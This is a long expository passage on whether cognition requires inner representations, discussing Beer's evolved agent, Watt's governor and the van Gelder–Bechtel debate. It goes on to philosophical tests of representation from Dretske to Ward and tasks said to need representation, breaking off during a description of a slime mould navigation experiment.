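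Barbara Webb built her cricket robot in the 1990s to test a hypothesis about how a female cricket finds a singing male. The female walks toward the song of her own species and ignores most other sounds. Webb's robot had two microphones and a circuit based on the cricket's ears, and it turned toward the side that responded first. The circuit could reset only in the gaps between syllables, so a song with the wrong rhythm didn't produce consistent turns. The robot could therefore approach the right kind of song without a separate mechanism for recognising it or a record of the singer's position. Rañó mentions a model of the same behaviour with only four neurons, and compares it to a combination of two of Braitenberg's vehicles.

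### Beer's evolved agent

A person designed the connections in all these machines. Randall Beer instead used an evolutionary algorithm for the simulated agent he analysed in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). The agent moves left and right while objects fall toward it, and its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven rays spread over 30° measure the distance to whatever they hit, and they feed a network of 14 neurons: seven sensory, five intermediate and two that control the motors. The algorithm varied the strengths of the connections and other settings, and kept the versions that scored well. The score depended only on the horizontal distance between agent and object at the end of each fall.

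After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in its evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It centres the object in its view, moves from side to side beneath it, and then settles under a circle or moves away from a diamond. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, notes that this scanning was an unexpected result of the evolutionary process.

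Beer found that the agent relies mainly on width to tell circles from diamonds. The circles are 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent generally avoids objects wider than about 33. When he changed a circle into a diamond as it fell, or a diamond into a circle, the agent's final response could still change until late in the trial, so the agent did not decide at a single early moment.

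Beer had the equation for every neuron because the agent was simulated, but nobody had chosen the connections with a purpose in mind, so the third premise depends on his analysis. He found no circle or corner detectors, and no evidence that any combination of the intermediate neurons stood for width. The same neurons were active at several points in both circle and diamond trials. The agent does have a memory, in that its response to an input depends on the network's current state. Beer argues that such internal state is enough for behaviour to depend on more than the immediate stimulus, and that calling all internal state "representation" would make the word meaningless.

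Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, re-examined this kind of task, counting a state as a representation if it stands in for something. He also found no representations in his first experiment, but agents with no internal state could do well, which makes the task a poor test of what internal states are for. When he made the task more demanding, the agents' internal states did qualify as representations. The contrast suggests that Beer's result depends on what the task requires, not on a general feature of evolved networks.

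### How far a working machine generalises

Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's and Beer's agents as apparent counterexamples to the claim that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Such examples don't show how animals steer, because a moth with a detailed inner map could follow exactly the same path to a lamp as Braitenberg's vehicle. Beer compares his agent to the frictionless planes of early physics, which were useful for understanding principles but not for predicting how a particular cart would roll. He doesn't offer it as a serious model of perception.

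Success with a lamp also does not show that the method will work for a target that gives off no signal. The lamp emits light, the cricket emits sound, and Beer acknowledges that his falling object is always in the agent's field of view. Purely reactive machines, which have no internal state, have an obvious difficulty when identical signals call for different responses. However, *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, by van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, starts from Stefano Nolfi's 2002 finding that reactive agents could cope with such ambiguity in a simple model. An agent that can move may be able to change what it senses until the two situations look different.

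According to Keijzer, critics of Brooks and Beer usually make two replies. The first is that these machines lack only a complete model of the world, and there are more modest kinds of representation. This doesn't challenge the numbered argument, whose conclusion is only about maps, but it blocks the further step to "no representation". The second is that the examples involve low-level control of movement, while thought, language and memory are different.

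In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark develops the second reply with the example of a child playing Beer's task as a video game. The child may move the wrong way and know at once that it is a mistake, but be unable to stop. Beer's agent has no judgement apart from its movement, so it cannot make this kind of mistake. Clark suspects that explaining the child will require inner states that stand for the shape or the goal. The example is a good reason not to extend Beer's conclusion to people, though it does not count against the agent's own success.

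### Whether the designer held the map

Another objection is that the map exists outside the machine. The engineer who crossed the wires knew that this would turn the vehicle toward light, so perhaps the vehicle relies on the engineer's knowledge to reach the lamp. This is partly right, because the wiring has to suit the surroundings and something has to explain why it does.

But this objection is wrong about the vehicle, because the engineer did not need to know where the lamp would be. The owner can put it anywhere in the room years later, and the vehicle will still turn toward it. The engineer knew a general rule about light and wheels, which is closer to one of Frank Ramsey's rules for judging than to his map of neighbouring space. The objection is correct about a clockwork toy built to roll three metres forward, turn left and roll two more to reach a particular lamp. Its designer needed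 a plan of the room, and if someone moves the lamp, the toy will go to the wrong place.

In Beer's case, no designer knew the strategy in advance. The evolutionary algorithm only kept the settings that scored well over many falls, which gives little reason to say that evolution held the map. These settings do reflect regularities in the simulated world, such as the fact that objects keep falling. When Beer held objects still 50 units away, the agent centred itself under the diamond and avoided the circle. Its connections suited moving objects, and by that point in a normal fall it would already have centred the circle or moved away from the diamond.

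## What an inner state must do to count as a representation

Beer thought that calling every internal state a representation would make the word meaningless, so an inner state must do more than affect behaviour to count as a representation. Philosophers disagree about how much more. Since 1995, they have often debated this using the example of a machine far simpler than Beer's agent, the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in the late eighteenth century.

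### How the governor works

A steam engine in a mill speeds up when workers disconnect some of the looms and slows down when they connect more. Watt steadied the engine's speed with a device that millwrights already used in windmills. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outward and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

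If θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, Ω the speed of the spindle, l the length of the arm, g the acceleration due to gravity and r a measure of friction, the arm moves according to the equation

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The first term on the right swings the arm outward, the second is gravity pulling it back, and the third damps the movement. A raised arm comes to rest where the first two balance, at cos θ = g/(lΩ²). For arms half a metre long, that is about 44° at 50 revolutions per minute, 60° at 60 and 69° at 70. Below about 42 revolutions per minute, the arms hang straight down. A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes with its load and the steam it receives. Because the steam depends on θ, neither equation can be solved without the other.

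A heavier load needs a wider valve, and the valve stays wider only if the governor's arms stay lower, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed. The simple thermostat that left its room at 16 °C had the same defect.

### Van Gelder's argument and Bechtel's reply

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one, which would measure the flywheel's speed and check it against the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the pressure change needed, work out the valve adjustment, make that adjustment and start again. Each step needs the result of an earlier one, so the device must contain something that stands for the speed. Watt's governor has no such sequence. It also has no separate part for the desired speed, because the proportions of the linkage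 determine roughly how fast the engine runs.

Van Gelder suggested that minds might work more like Watt's governor than like the computational governor. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he later developed this into the slogan that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, meaning systems best described by how their quantities change together over time. He offered this as an open empirical hypothesis.

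Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so enables a system to behave appropriately toward it. He gave four reasons why it is misleading to say that the arm angle stands in for the engine's speed in this way. Bechtel answered all four in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder first argued that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replied that engineers can rely on the idea without using the word. The governor has three components that work on different principles: steam pressure drives the flywheel against its load, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed cannot operate the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that could operate the valve.

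Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but said that there is more than a correlation here, because the valve uses the arms' angle. Van Gelder's third argument was that the correlation fails whenever the speed is changing. If the engine jumps from 50 to 60 revolutions per minute, the arms take time to rise from 44° to 60°, and the valve responds to their position as they rise. Bechtel replied that the arms only misrepresent the speed partly and briefly, and that any theory of representation has to allow for error.

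Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, and that this relationship is too subtle for the ordinary concept of representation. Bechtel saw no reason why a state could not stand in for something it helps to change. A navigator's estimate of a ship's position, for example, stands in for the position and also helps change it, because the navigator uses the estimate to set the course.

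These replies answer the objections about the lag and the mutual influence, but they don't settle what "standing in" means. If an engineer jammed the arms at 44°, the valve would stay at the opening suited to 50 revolutions per minute, however fast the engine ran. The speed therefore affects the valve only through the arms. Van Gelder could accept this and reply that it makes the arms a link in a causal chain, which Bechtel merely calls a representation.

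Chemero's *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* (2000) turned this suspicion into a challenge. Given the starting conditions and the load, the two equations predict the speed and the angle at every later moment. Saying that the angle represents the speed changes none of these predictions, so a defender of representations must explain what purpose the claim serves.

The philosopher Nielsen answered that a representational account could add something to the equations only if it were as detailed as they are. For the governor, it would have to specify which angle stands for which speed, over what range, and how large the error is while the arms are catching up with a change in speed. The equations supply this information, showing, for example, that no resting angle distinguishes 20 revolutions per minute from 40. Nielsen concluded that the two accounts are compatible, and that the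 result is better called a dynamical account of the governor's representational structure.

The representational description does seem to add an account of what could replace the arms. An electric speed sensor obeys different equations, but it could do the same job if its output varied with speed in a way that a motorised valve could use. This is a modest gain, and an engineer could express it by calling both devices "speed sensors".

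Chris Eliasmith objected instead that the governor can't support a new conception of cognition. Even if it contains no representations, a person might still need them to plan next week's journey. Bechtel likewise suspected that van Gelder's allies were really rejecting higher-level representations, such as concepts and diagrams, and he did not use the governor to defend those.

### Detectors and their users

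Bechtel's reply combines two theories of representation. Fred Dretske started from information. A column of mercury carries information about temperature because temperature reliably causes its height. But tree rings carry information about a tree's age in much the same way, and they can't misrepresent it. Dretske therefore required that a representation have the function of carrying its information, a function it can fail to perform.

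The governor's arms vary with speed, and Watt connected them to the valve for that reason, so they pass the test. But Watt gave them their function, just as a carmaker gives a fuel gauge its function. Dretske was more interested in states that acquire their function during an animal's life, when the animal learns to use them because of what they indicate. The governor does not learn, so passing the test does not mean it has beliefs.

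Ruth Millikan gave more weight to the user of a representation. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, for example, but most never do. In Bechtel's illustration of her view, an instrument for detecting radiation leaks gives only false alarms because no leak ever occurs. Its alarms still represent leaks, even though they have never varied with them. Attention to the user can also make the content more specific. Certain cells in a frog's retina fire when a small blob moves past, but they are called bug detectors rather than blob detectors because the frog responds in a way suited to catching bugs.

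The arms also pass Millikan's test, because the valve is the user and can steady the engine only if the arm angle suits the speed. Millikan held that some simple signals both describe and direct. On this reading, an angle of 60° would mean both that the spindle is turning at 60 revolutions per minute and that the valve should close to a certain point.

### William Ramsey's job description challenge

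Critics think a test that the governor passes must be too easy. William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), separated the question of what a representation is about from the question of what makes something a representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains that the "job description challenge" is to answer the second question. A theory must describe how a physical system uses a state in a way that makes the state's content relevant to what it does. The theory should also fit our ordinary idea of representation, formed from things like maps, books and memories, without applying to almost everything.

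William Ramsey argued that detectors, which he called receptors, do not count as representations. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but we wouldn't say its role is to represent them. If detectors counted, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that thinking involves states triggered by particular conditions, which he called a "remarkably boring thesis". He preferred to call detectors relay switches. By this standard, the governor's arms are a relay from the flywheel to the valve.

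The argument depends on how closely a scientific term should follow everyday usage. Robert Rupert, whose objection Ward reports, thinks the two can differ. Physicists, for example, don't count holding a heavy suitcase still as "work". Rupert thinks a detector can be a genuine mental representation when it belongs to a cognitive system. On this view, the frog's bug detectors may count as representations, but the governor doesn't, because it isn't part of any cognitive system.

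William Ramsey accepted states that a system uses as a model as representations. According to a review of his book *Representation Reconsidered* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought many classical computer models of thought contain simulations of their subject, and that treating their inner states as representations explains how the programs solve problems. A navigator's plot is a simulation in this sense, because moving the pencil mark stands in for sailing the ship.

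### Structural representation

Philosophers call inner states of this sort structural representations. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, set out four conditions:

- The relations among the parts of the inner structure match relations among the parts of its subject, at least closely enough for the task.
- The match guides what the system does.
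- The system can use the structure "offline", when it isn't dealing with the subject directly, as in planning a route.
- The system can detect a mismatch between the structure and its subject, and so correct the structure.

The governor's arms arguably meet the first two conditions. Each higher angle corresponds to a higher engine speed, and the valve depends on this order. The arms fail the third, because they hang down and do nothing without a turning flywheel. They also fail the fourth, because the governor corrects the engine's speed but no part of it checks whether the arms' angle matches that speed. If a hinge rusted and the arms stuck too low, the valve would go on admitting too much steam.

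Lee and Calder present the four conditions as sufficient for representation but not necessary, so the governor, which fails them, may still represent in some other way. They also point out that the account leaves open how much of cognition uses structural representations. Reasoning about imaginary situations might involve them even if a bacterium has none.

Critics doubt that the conditions separate maps from detectors. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that many supposed detectors also have a structure that resembles what they detect. Any state that can take a range of values will have such a structure in the same weak sense as the arms, whose larger angles go with higher speeds. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, goes further and argues that some detectors meet all four conditions of the most demanding version of the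 account. If detectors are only relays, meeting the conditions cannot show that something is more than a relay.

One could equally conclude that detectors able to do all this count as representations. Either way, the criticism does not change the physical differences between the arms and a chart. A navigator can work out a new course from the parts of a chart, while an arm, like the improved thermostat's running total, has only one value at a time.

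### Shea and Dennett

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea argues that an inner state represents something if its relation to that thing helps to explain how the system achieves an outcome it has the function of producing. The relation may be a correlation, as with a detector, or a structural match, as with a map. The function must come from evolution, learning or design, and the system must produce the outcome reliably across different inputs and circumstances.

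The governor keeps an engine's speed within limits under many loads, as Watt designed it to do, and the correlation between arm angle and engine speed helps explain how. The arm angle therefore seems to count as a representation on Shea's account. It is a marginal case, though, because Shea's approach is most useful where a system combines several inner states to determine its behavior. In the governor, a single state drives the valve directly, and a causal explanation that doesn't mention representation explains nearly as much.

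Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. This test does not examine the system's inner states. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance, in contrast to the design stance, in which we rely on what a device is built to do, and the physical stance, in which we calculate from physical laws. We could correctly predict what the governor will do by assuming that it believes the engine is running too fast and wants to slow it down, but anyone who knew what a governor is for could make the same prediction without mentioning beliefs.

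Dennett accepted that simple devices such as thermostats can be described as having beliefs, but he used the thermostat to show how little content those beliefs have. The same mechanism, attached to different equipment, could regulate something other than a room's temperature, so its supposed beliefs are hardly about rooms or heat. As a system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer accounts of what its beliefs are about fit its behaviour. Even when attributing beliefs to a system successfully predicts what it does, that success doesn't show which part of the system, if any, is a representation.

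### States that direct action

All these tests were designed mainly for states that describe how things are, not for states that specify a target. Ward calls states that shape what a system does "directive", and asks which of them are representations. Intentions and desires clearly are. Ward calls the states at the other extreme "triggers", which reliably cause one specific behaviour. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen by pushing blood around the body, but they don't represent an instruction to deliver it. Similarly, a nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract without representing a command to contract.

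Ward holds that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time and how much money they have. The intention explains why the person would get the ingredient in all these circumstances. A state in the part of a monkey's brain that prepares movements may likewise produce a grasp with different fingers or from a different starting position. It needn't ever have done so, as long as it could if, say, the monkey injured a finger.

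The word "specific" rules out background conditions. Parts of the brain that maintain balance help a person throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because small changes in their state don't correspond to small changes in the throw.

Ward applies the account to the governor in a footnote. The arm angle sets how far the valve opens, but only ever in one way, by moving the parts that link the arms to the valve, so it is not a directive representation of the valve's opening. This is compatible with Bechtel's view that the angle represents the engine's speed, since that representation would be descriptive, not directive.

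The difficulty is deciding what counts as a different behaviour. William Ramsey suggested to Ward that a heart beating 80 times a minute might be doing something different from one beating at 90. If so, the heart has many ways to circulate blood and would count as a representation after all. Ward offers two replies. The purposes of an explanation might determine which differences matter, though then a state would be a representation only relative to those purposes. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the mechanism that responds to the state treats them differently. Ward admits that this second reply may be circular and needs more work.

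### The thermostat's set point

Ward doesn't discuss thermostats, so the application of the account here is this report's own. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20 °C in the room described earlier, and the controller has integral action, so the room reaches the set point. Turning the dial up one degree makes the room settle one degree warmer, so the setting makes a specific contribution to the outcome.

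It is less clear that it does so through different behaviours. The heater must supply more heat on a cold day than on a mild one, but this looks like one behaviour in different amounts, as with the heart. A heater that can only be on or off does respond differently to those two conditions, so someone could argue that it has two behaviours. But then almost every adjustable controller would count as having directive representations, and Ward wants an account that makes them harder to find.

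Suppose the same dial also controls an air conditioner. When the outside air is at 30 °C, the room gains heat, and the equipment removes it without any change to the setting. The same setting now produces the same room temperature by heating in cold weather and cooling in hot weather. The heating-only dial is a borderline case, but there are good reasons to say this one passes.

An engineer could give the governor a similar part by fitting a screw to adjust the linkage. The screw's position would specify roughly how fast the engine should run, and it would be about as borderline a representation as the heating-only dial. The arm angle would still fail the test. A device may therefore represent its target without representing its present condition, or the other way round.

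Even if the thermostat clearly passed Ward's test, that wouldn't mean it had a map. A ship's intended track passes easily, because the navigator uses it to order different headings in different currents, but the track alone doesn't show where the rocks are.

### How scientists use the word

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers to find out whether scientists who study the brain have settled on one of these tests. After exclusions, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. A very large majority in each group answered yes to the question "Does cognition involve representations?"

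Participants were much less sure about particular cases. They read about experiments in which a brain area, or a single neuron, responded to pictures of faces, and rated six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1, "strongly agree", to 7, "strongly disagree". Neuroscientists and psychologists were comfortable with the statements that the brain activity responded to the faces, processed them or carried information about them. The average answer on whether it represented them was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps.

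Favela and Machery also varied whether the response came from one neuron or a whole area, which made little difference. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation when the area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but the effect for neuroscientists was too small to be significant. Telling participants that the area was part of a larger network for recognising faces had no detectable effect on their use of "represents", although many philosophers think a state must be used by the rest of the system to count as a representation. In a final case, an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, philosophers less so.

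The survey is good evidence that scientists don't apply one agreed test to short descriptions of brain activity, but weaker evidence that they are confused. Richmond (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation*, objects that the design doesn't suit the study's larger goal and that its conclusion relies on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. A neutral answer could also be sensible when a description leaves out most of what a researcher would want to know. In their *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery agree with Baker's suggestion that neuroscientists who speak of brain states as representing things shouldn't be taken literally.

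Researchers also disagree about what to do about the imprecision of the word "representation". Favela and Machery's *Precis* (2024) considers reforming the concept or eliminating it, and doubts that either would succeed. It also suggests accepting the imprecision, which may even help different fields compare their work. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, calls this a sad fate for such a deep and important concept. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend the ambiguity as a sign of science in progress.

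### The tests applied to two cases

| Test | Governor's arm angle | Navigator's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske: it has the function of carrying information | Passes, with a function given by Watt | Passes, with a function given by the chart-makers |
| Millikan: it guides a user whose success depends on its being right | Passes, with the valve as user | Passes, with the navigator as user |
| William Ramsey: its role is recognisably that of a representation | Fails, as a relay | Passes |
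| Lee and Calder: it meets all four structural conditions | Fails on offline use and detectable error | Passes, since the navigator can plan in harbour and correct the chart |
| Shea: its relation to the world explains reliable success | Passes, marginally | Passes, as part of a system that includes the navigator |
| Dennett: attributing beliefs to the whole system helps to predict it | Adds nothing to knowing what a governor is for | Passes for the navigator with the chart, who will make the chart's mistakes |
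| Ward: it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours | Fails | Does not apply to the printed coastline; the intended track passes |

The tests give the same result for the chart but different results for the governor, although everyone accepts the same account of how the governor works. No measurement of a steam engine could show whether van Gelder or Bechtel was right, so that part of their dispute is about the word "representation". Biologists, however, are still trying to discover how an ant finds its way home. They can ask questions whose answers don't depend on what anyone calls a representation, such as whether some state inside the ant goes on guiding it when it can't sense the nest, whether the parts of that state are related as places are, and whether altering the state would send the ant somewhere else.

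## Tasks that are said to need a representation

Some philosophers think an inner state does the job of a representation when it keeps guiding an animal after the animal has lost contact with its target. John Haugeland used plants to make this point in a passage of *Representational Genera* (1991) that a reader quotes in the comments on *representing plants* (2017). Leaves that follow the sun needn't represent it, because the sun itself can guide them. But if the relevant thing is not reliably present, something else can stand in for it and guide behaviour. Haugeland called this stand-in a representation, provided it belonged to a wider scheme of such stand-ins.

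In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio used this idea to limit what could be concluded from the work of Brooks, Beer and van Gelder. They granted that the robots and the governor might work without representations, but in each case the surroundings supplied a signal that could drive the behaviour. Clark and Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent, merely possible or highly abstract. For example, someone planning tomorrow's journey can't rely on signals from the road, and no robot insect had done anything comparable. They didn't claim to have proved that such problems require representations, and Facchin (2026) points out in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that they allowed that someone might one day explain these abilities without representations.

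The category is very broad. On standard theories of vision, it includes even seeing a ball, since a ball of twice the size at twice the distance casts the same image on the retina. Facchin argues that people who accept those theories must admit that simple robots have been solving representation-hungry problems all along. The argument applies only to people who accept the theories, but it is a good reason to consider separately what each condition requires. That might be a memory, a map, or a model of consequences, meaning some inner means of predicting an action's results.

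### Kirsh's reply to Brooks

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, had already tried to identify which tasks need more than present signals. He took Brooks to be suggesting that 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he agreed that a surprising amount doesn't. In a jigsaw puzzle, the player can see or feel whether a piece fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. On this view, present signals are enough when the agent can perceive the relevant cues and no step that looks good now leads to a dead end later.

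Kirsh listed activities that go beyond this: dealing with other agents whose behaviour one has to predict, preparing for events out of sensory range, following a recipe or advice, solving problems such as how much paper it takes to wrap a parcel, and creative activities such as playing music. Someone making tea can pour by eye, but has to think about how many guests are coming before laying out the cups.

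Kirsh's argument is about concepts, though. For him, having a concept includes being able to recognise a property that several things share and to consider whether other things have it too. The person wrapping the parcel may need the concept of size and some way of estimating, but doesn't need a map.

### A target that cannot be sensed

A vehicle needs to store only one number, the direction of a lamp, to finish its turn after someone covers the lamp. Young sunflowers turn back toward the east during the night, before the sun rises, and a daily clock that controls growth on the two sides of the stem can produce this movement without even a record of where the sun is.

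The same is largely true of distant targets. Keijzer notes that a person can cross a city by recognising the few places where they need to turn and following the street in between. This requires remembering the turns, but not the city's layout. Facchin describes a first-time visitor to Milan who lands at Malpensa, about 60 km away, and wants to see the cathedral. She gets there by reading signs, consulting the metro maps and asking people. She has no stored location for the cathedral, but she must keep in mind that it is her destination to know which signs to follow.

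Even the memory may be outside the agent's control system. Facchin cites robots with no memory storage that learn to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze. They keep the information they need in their position relative to the walls. An absent target therefore requires some record, or a present signal connected with the target, but not a map.

### Feedback that arrives too late

Suppose the lamp-seeking vehicle starts out pointing 40° away from the lamp. Once a second it turns by half the angle its sensors report, but each report is two seconds old. After two seconds the vehicle points straight at the lamp, but the sensors still report 40°, so it keeps turning. After four seconds it is 30° off on the other side.

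The designer could make the vehicle turn through only a tenth of the reported angle. It then doesn't overshoot, but after six seconds it is still 18° off. It would be better to have the vehicle subtract from each old report the turns it has made since then. The errors are then 20°, 10° and 5°, as they would be without the delay. This vehicle has a memory of its last two turns and a very small model of consequences, which predicts its present heading from those turns. The prediction will be wrong for two seconds if somebody knocks the vehicle sideways.

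The philosopher Rick Grush calls an inner model of this kind an emulator. UC San Diego's *Representation 1*, a set of lecture slides, explains his proposal that people correct a reach using predicted feedback, because the real feedback comes too late. An emulator can also run while the body is still. A robot called Murphy learned a model of its arm by watching its own movements and their results, and could then try out a reach around an obstacle before making it. Grush reserves the word "representation" for models that an agent can use off-line, as a chess player tries moves on a second board.

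When feedback arrives late, an agent may need a model to predict the consequences of its actions, at least when the task demands both speed and accuracy. Dragonflies chasing prey face such delays. But the model only has to cover the agent's own movements, and it may contain nothing about how places are arranged.

### A target defined by an abstract property

The pope's ring, robes and staff don share a distinctive look, so someone who wants to collect the pope's belongings can't search for one shape or colour. Clark and Toribio thought that a system responding to a property like belonging to the pope would first have to bring the different inputs together in a common inner state, and that this state would represent the property.

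Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), reply that different causes can have the same effect without the effect representing them. A small piece of iron will move if someone pushes it, blows on it or holds a magnet near it, but its movement doesn't represent those causes. Facchin adds the case of a neural network that distinguishes rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. No single feature of the echo separates the two, yet a network achieves high accuracy without a middle layer, which is where researchers usually look for representations. Networks with a middle layer did better on the same task, so the layer can improve accuracy even though high accuracy doesn't require it.

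The echo contains all the information needed to tell rocks from mines, however complicated the pattern. The pope's ring is different because its appearance doesn't show who owns it, so the collector has to have learned this or find a label. Clark and Toribio's own example also depends on information that is missing from the present signal. Macaques avoid fights with others they have seen grooming a high-ranking female, since she may come to her groomer's aid. Facchin suggests that they may simply associate animals that spend time close together. They would still need a memory of those associations, though it would be simpler than a record of the social hierarchy.

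Kim Sterelny argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that animals would come to use many cues because predators, prey and rivals hide and mislead, which makes an animal that relies on one cue easy to fool. A bird that identifies hawks only by their outline in flight will ignore a hawk on a branch and flee from a kite. A bird that also uses calls, posture and the alarm of other birds can keep track of the hawk when one cue fails. Its inner state then varies with the hawk more reliably than with any particular sight or sound. This more sophisticated detector makes it easier to say that the state is about hawks, but the bird still doesn't need a map.

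### A route chosen before moving

Suppose a walker reaches a fork and has time to try only one path. One leads to a village and the other to a cliff. If she has been here before, she needs to remember only to take the left path. If she hasn't, and there is no signpost, she needs some way of working out where each path leads, such as a model of consequences. She needs a map only if she has not learned the route and must derive it from the positions of places.

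The need for a representation comes from the consequences of a mistake. With a whole day to spare, the walker could try one path and come back, so Kirsh limited his argument to actions that have irreversible bad effects later. An animal can also look at routes instead of trying them. According to Facchin, jumping spiders choose a route to their prey after making movements that let them see the most direct path. A spider that loses sight of its prey on the way has to retain something of what it saw, but this could be a short series of landmarks to head for.

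### A new target in the same surroundings

A courier reaches the same crossroads on two mornings. On Monday he has to go left to the bakery, and on Tuesday right to the station. The crossroads looks the same both days, so something else must account for the difference. Unless he has a note in his hand, he needs an inner state that specifies the target, as the setting of a dial does, and that affects which way he turns.

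The courier could have learned a separate route for every journey. Ten places make 90 journeys, counting each direction separately, and a hundred places make 9,900. A map with a hundred marks would contain the information for all of them, including journeys he has never made. This is a strong practical argument for a map when there are many targets, and a later theorem about agents with many goals makes it more exact for models of consequences. The argument isn't conclusive, because the surroundings may make the task easy. If every building had a tower visible from everywhere in town, he could walk toward the right one without a map.

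Sterelny's second condition is that an inner state be decoupled, meaning that it tracks some feature of the world without being tied to one response. The belief that the bakery is beside the bridge can help someone to buy bread, avoid the baker or direct a stranger, whereas the chicken's state concerning caterpillars has only one use. Using many cues doesn't make a state decoupled, since a bird might track hawks by a dozen cues and still respond in only one way.

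### A ship with a chart and a termite colony

Ismael (2010), in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, asks what a system gains by steering with a chart. The example is a ship, including its crew and instruments. Nobody aboard, including the captain, has a plan of the whole ship's activity. Each sailor follows a simple script, such as taking a reading and passing it on. The crew combine the readings on the chart to plot the ship's position, compare it with the destination and choose a direction. They then give the orders that move the ship, and the next readings show the result.

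A termite colony builds elaborate structures without such a chart. It can do this because each termite responds in a set way to its immediate surroundings, without knowing what most of the others are doing. Daniel Dennett has compared human minds to termite colonies, partly because nobody has found a captain in the brain. Ismael replies that the lack of a captain doesn't matter, since the ship doesn't depend on one person who understands everything either. The ship depends on bringing information together in one representation, which in a computer or a brain could be spread across many parts.

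The chart records the coast independently of where the ship is, and a separate mark gives the ship's position. Moving the mark changes which stored information matters, so the same light on the port bow may call for a turn in one place and no change of course in another. The crew can also avoid a reef beyond the horizon, plan a passage in several stages, or change destination without learning new responses. An owner can redirect the ship with one order, while redirecting the termites would require changing conditions in many places.

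Plotting a position takes time and computation, and Ismael accepts that reflexes are often better at controlling rapid movement. Conditioning is another alternative, but it works only if circumstances change more slowly than the animal learns. Ismael concludes that a freely moving system can adapt its responses to its location only by representing that location explicitly. This is too strong as a general claim, because a pilot following a line of lit buoys responds correctly at each point in the channel without plotting a position. But the buoys won't help if the owner orders the ship to an unmarked harbour.

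### A sideboard that is no longer there

Degenaar and Myin doubt that the absence of an object is ever, by itself, a reason to posit a representation. They imagine someone who has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years. Somebody removes it, and she still walks the same curve, perhaps in the dark and without noticing the change. If she avoided the sideboard without representing it, removing it can't have given her a representation of it.

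The argument against representations has also been extended to visual imagination. Some theories treat seeing as a skilled activity, in which a person moves the eyes and head and responds to what changes, without positing an inner picture. Imagining could then be a partial repetition of that activity. People who imagine an object tend to make eye movements like those they would make if they were looking at it. Theories that explain seeing by inner representations can also accommodate this evidence, so conclusions about imagination depend on what one already thinks about perception.

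The argument refutes the claim that absence alone makes representations necessary. But the woman's curved path is an old habit that no longer suits the hallway. Suppose instead that a friend tells her in the afternoon that the sideboard is now against the opposite wall, and that night she avoids it in the dark on her first attempt. Her old habit would take her straight into it, so she must have kept a record of its new position and used it to produce a movement she had never made before. Even someone who refuses to call this record a representation must accept that she has it.

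### A slime mould and its trail

Some organisms leave such records on the ground. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with many nuclei and no nervous system, leaves a mat of translucent slime wherever it crawls. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) first offered it a Y-shaped maze with identical food at the end of each arm. When one arm was coated with slime, 39 of 40 slime moulds took the clean one. When both arms were coated, they showed no preference, so the slime discourages them but doesn't stop them.

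The main experiment used a trap familiar from robotics. The researchers laid a U-shaped strip of dry acetate on agar jelly, between the slime mould and a well of glucose. The glucose spread through the agar under the strip and drew the organism into the U. The organism couldn't cross the dry surface, so it had to move away from the food before it could reach it. Half the dishes had clean agar, on which the organism could detect and avoid its own trail. In the others, slime already covered the agar, so the organism couldn't tell its new trail from the slime around it.

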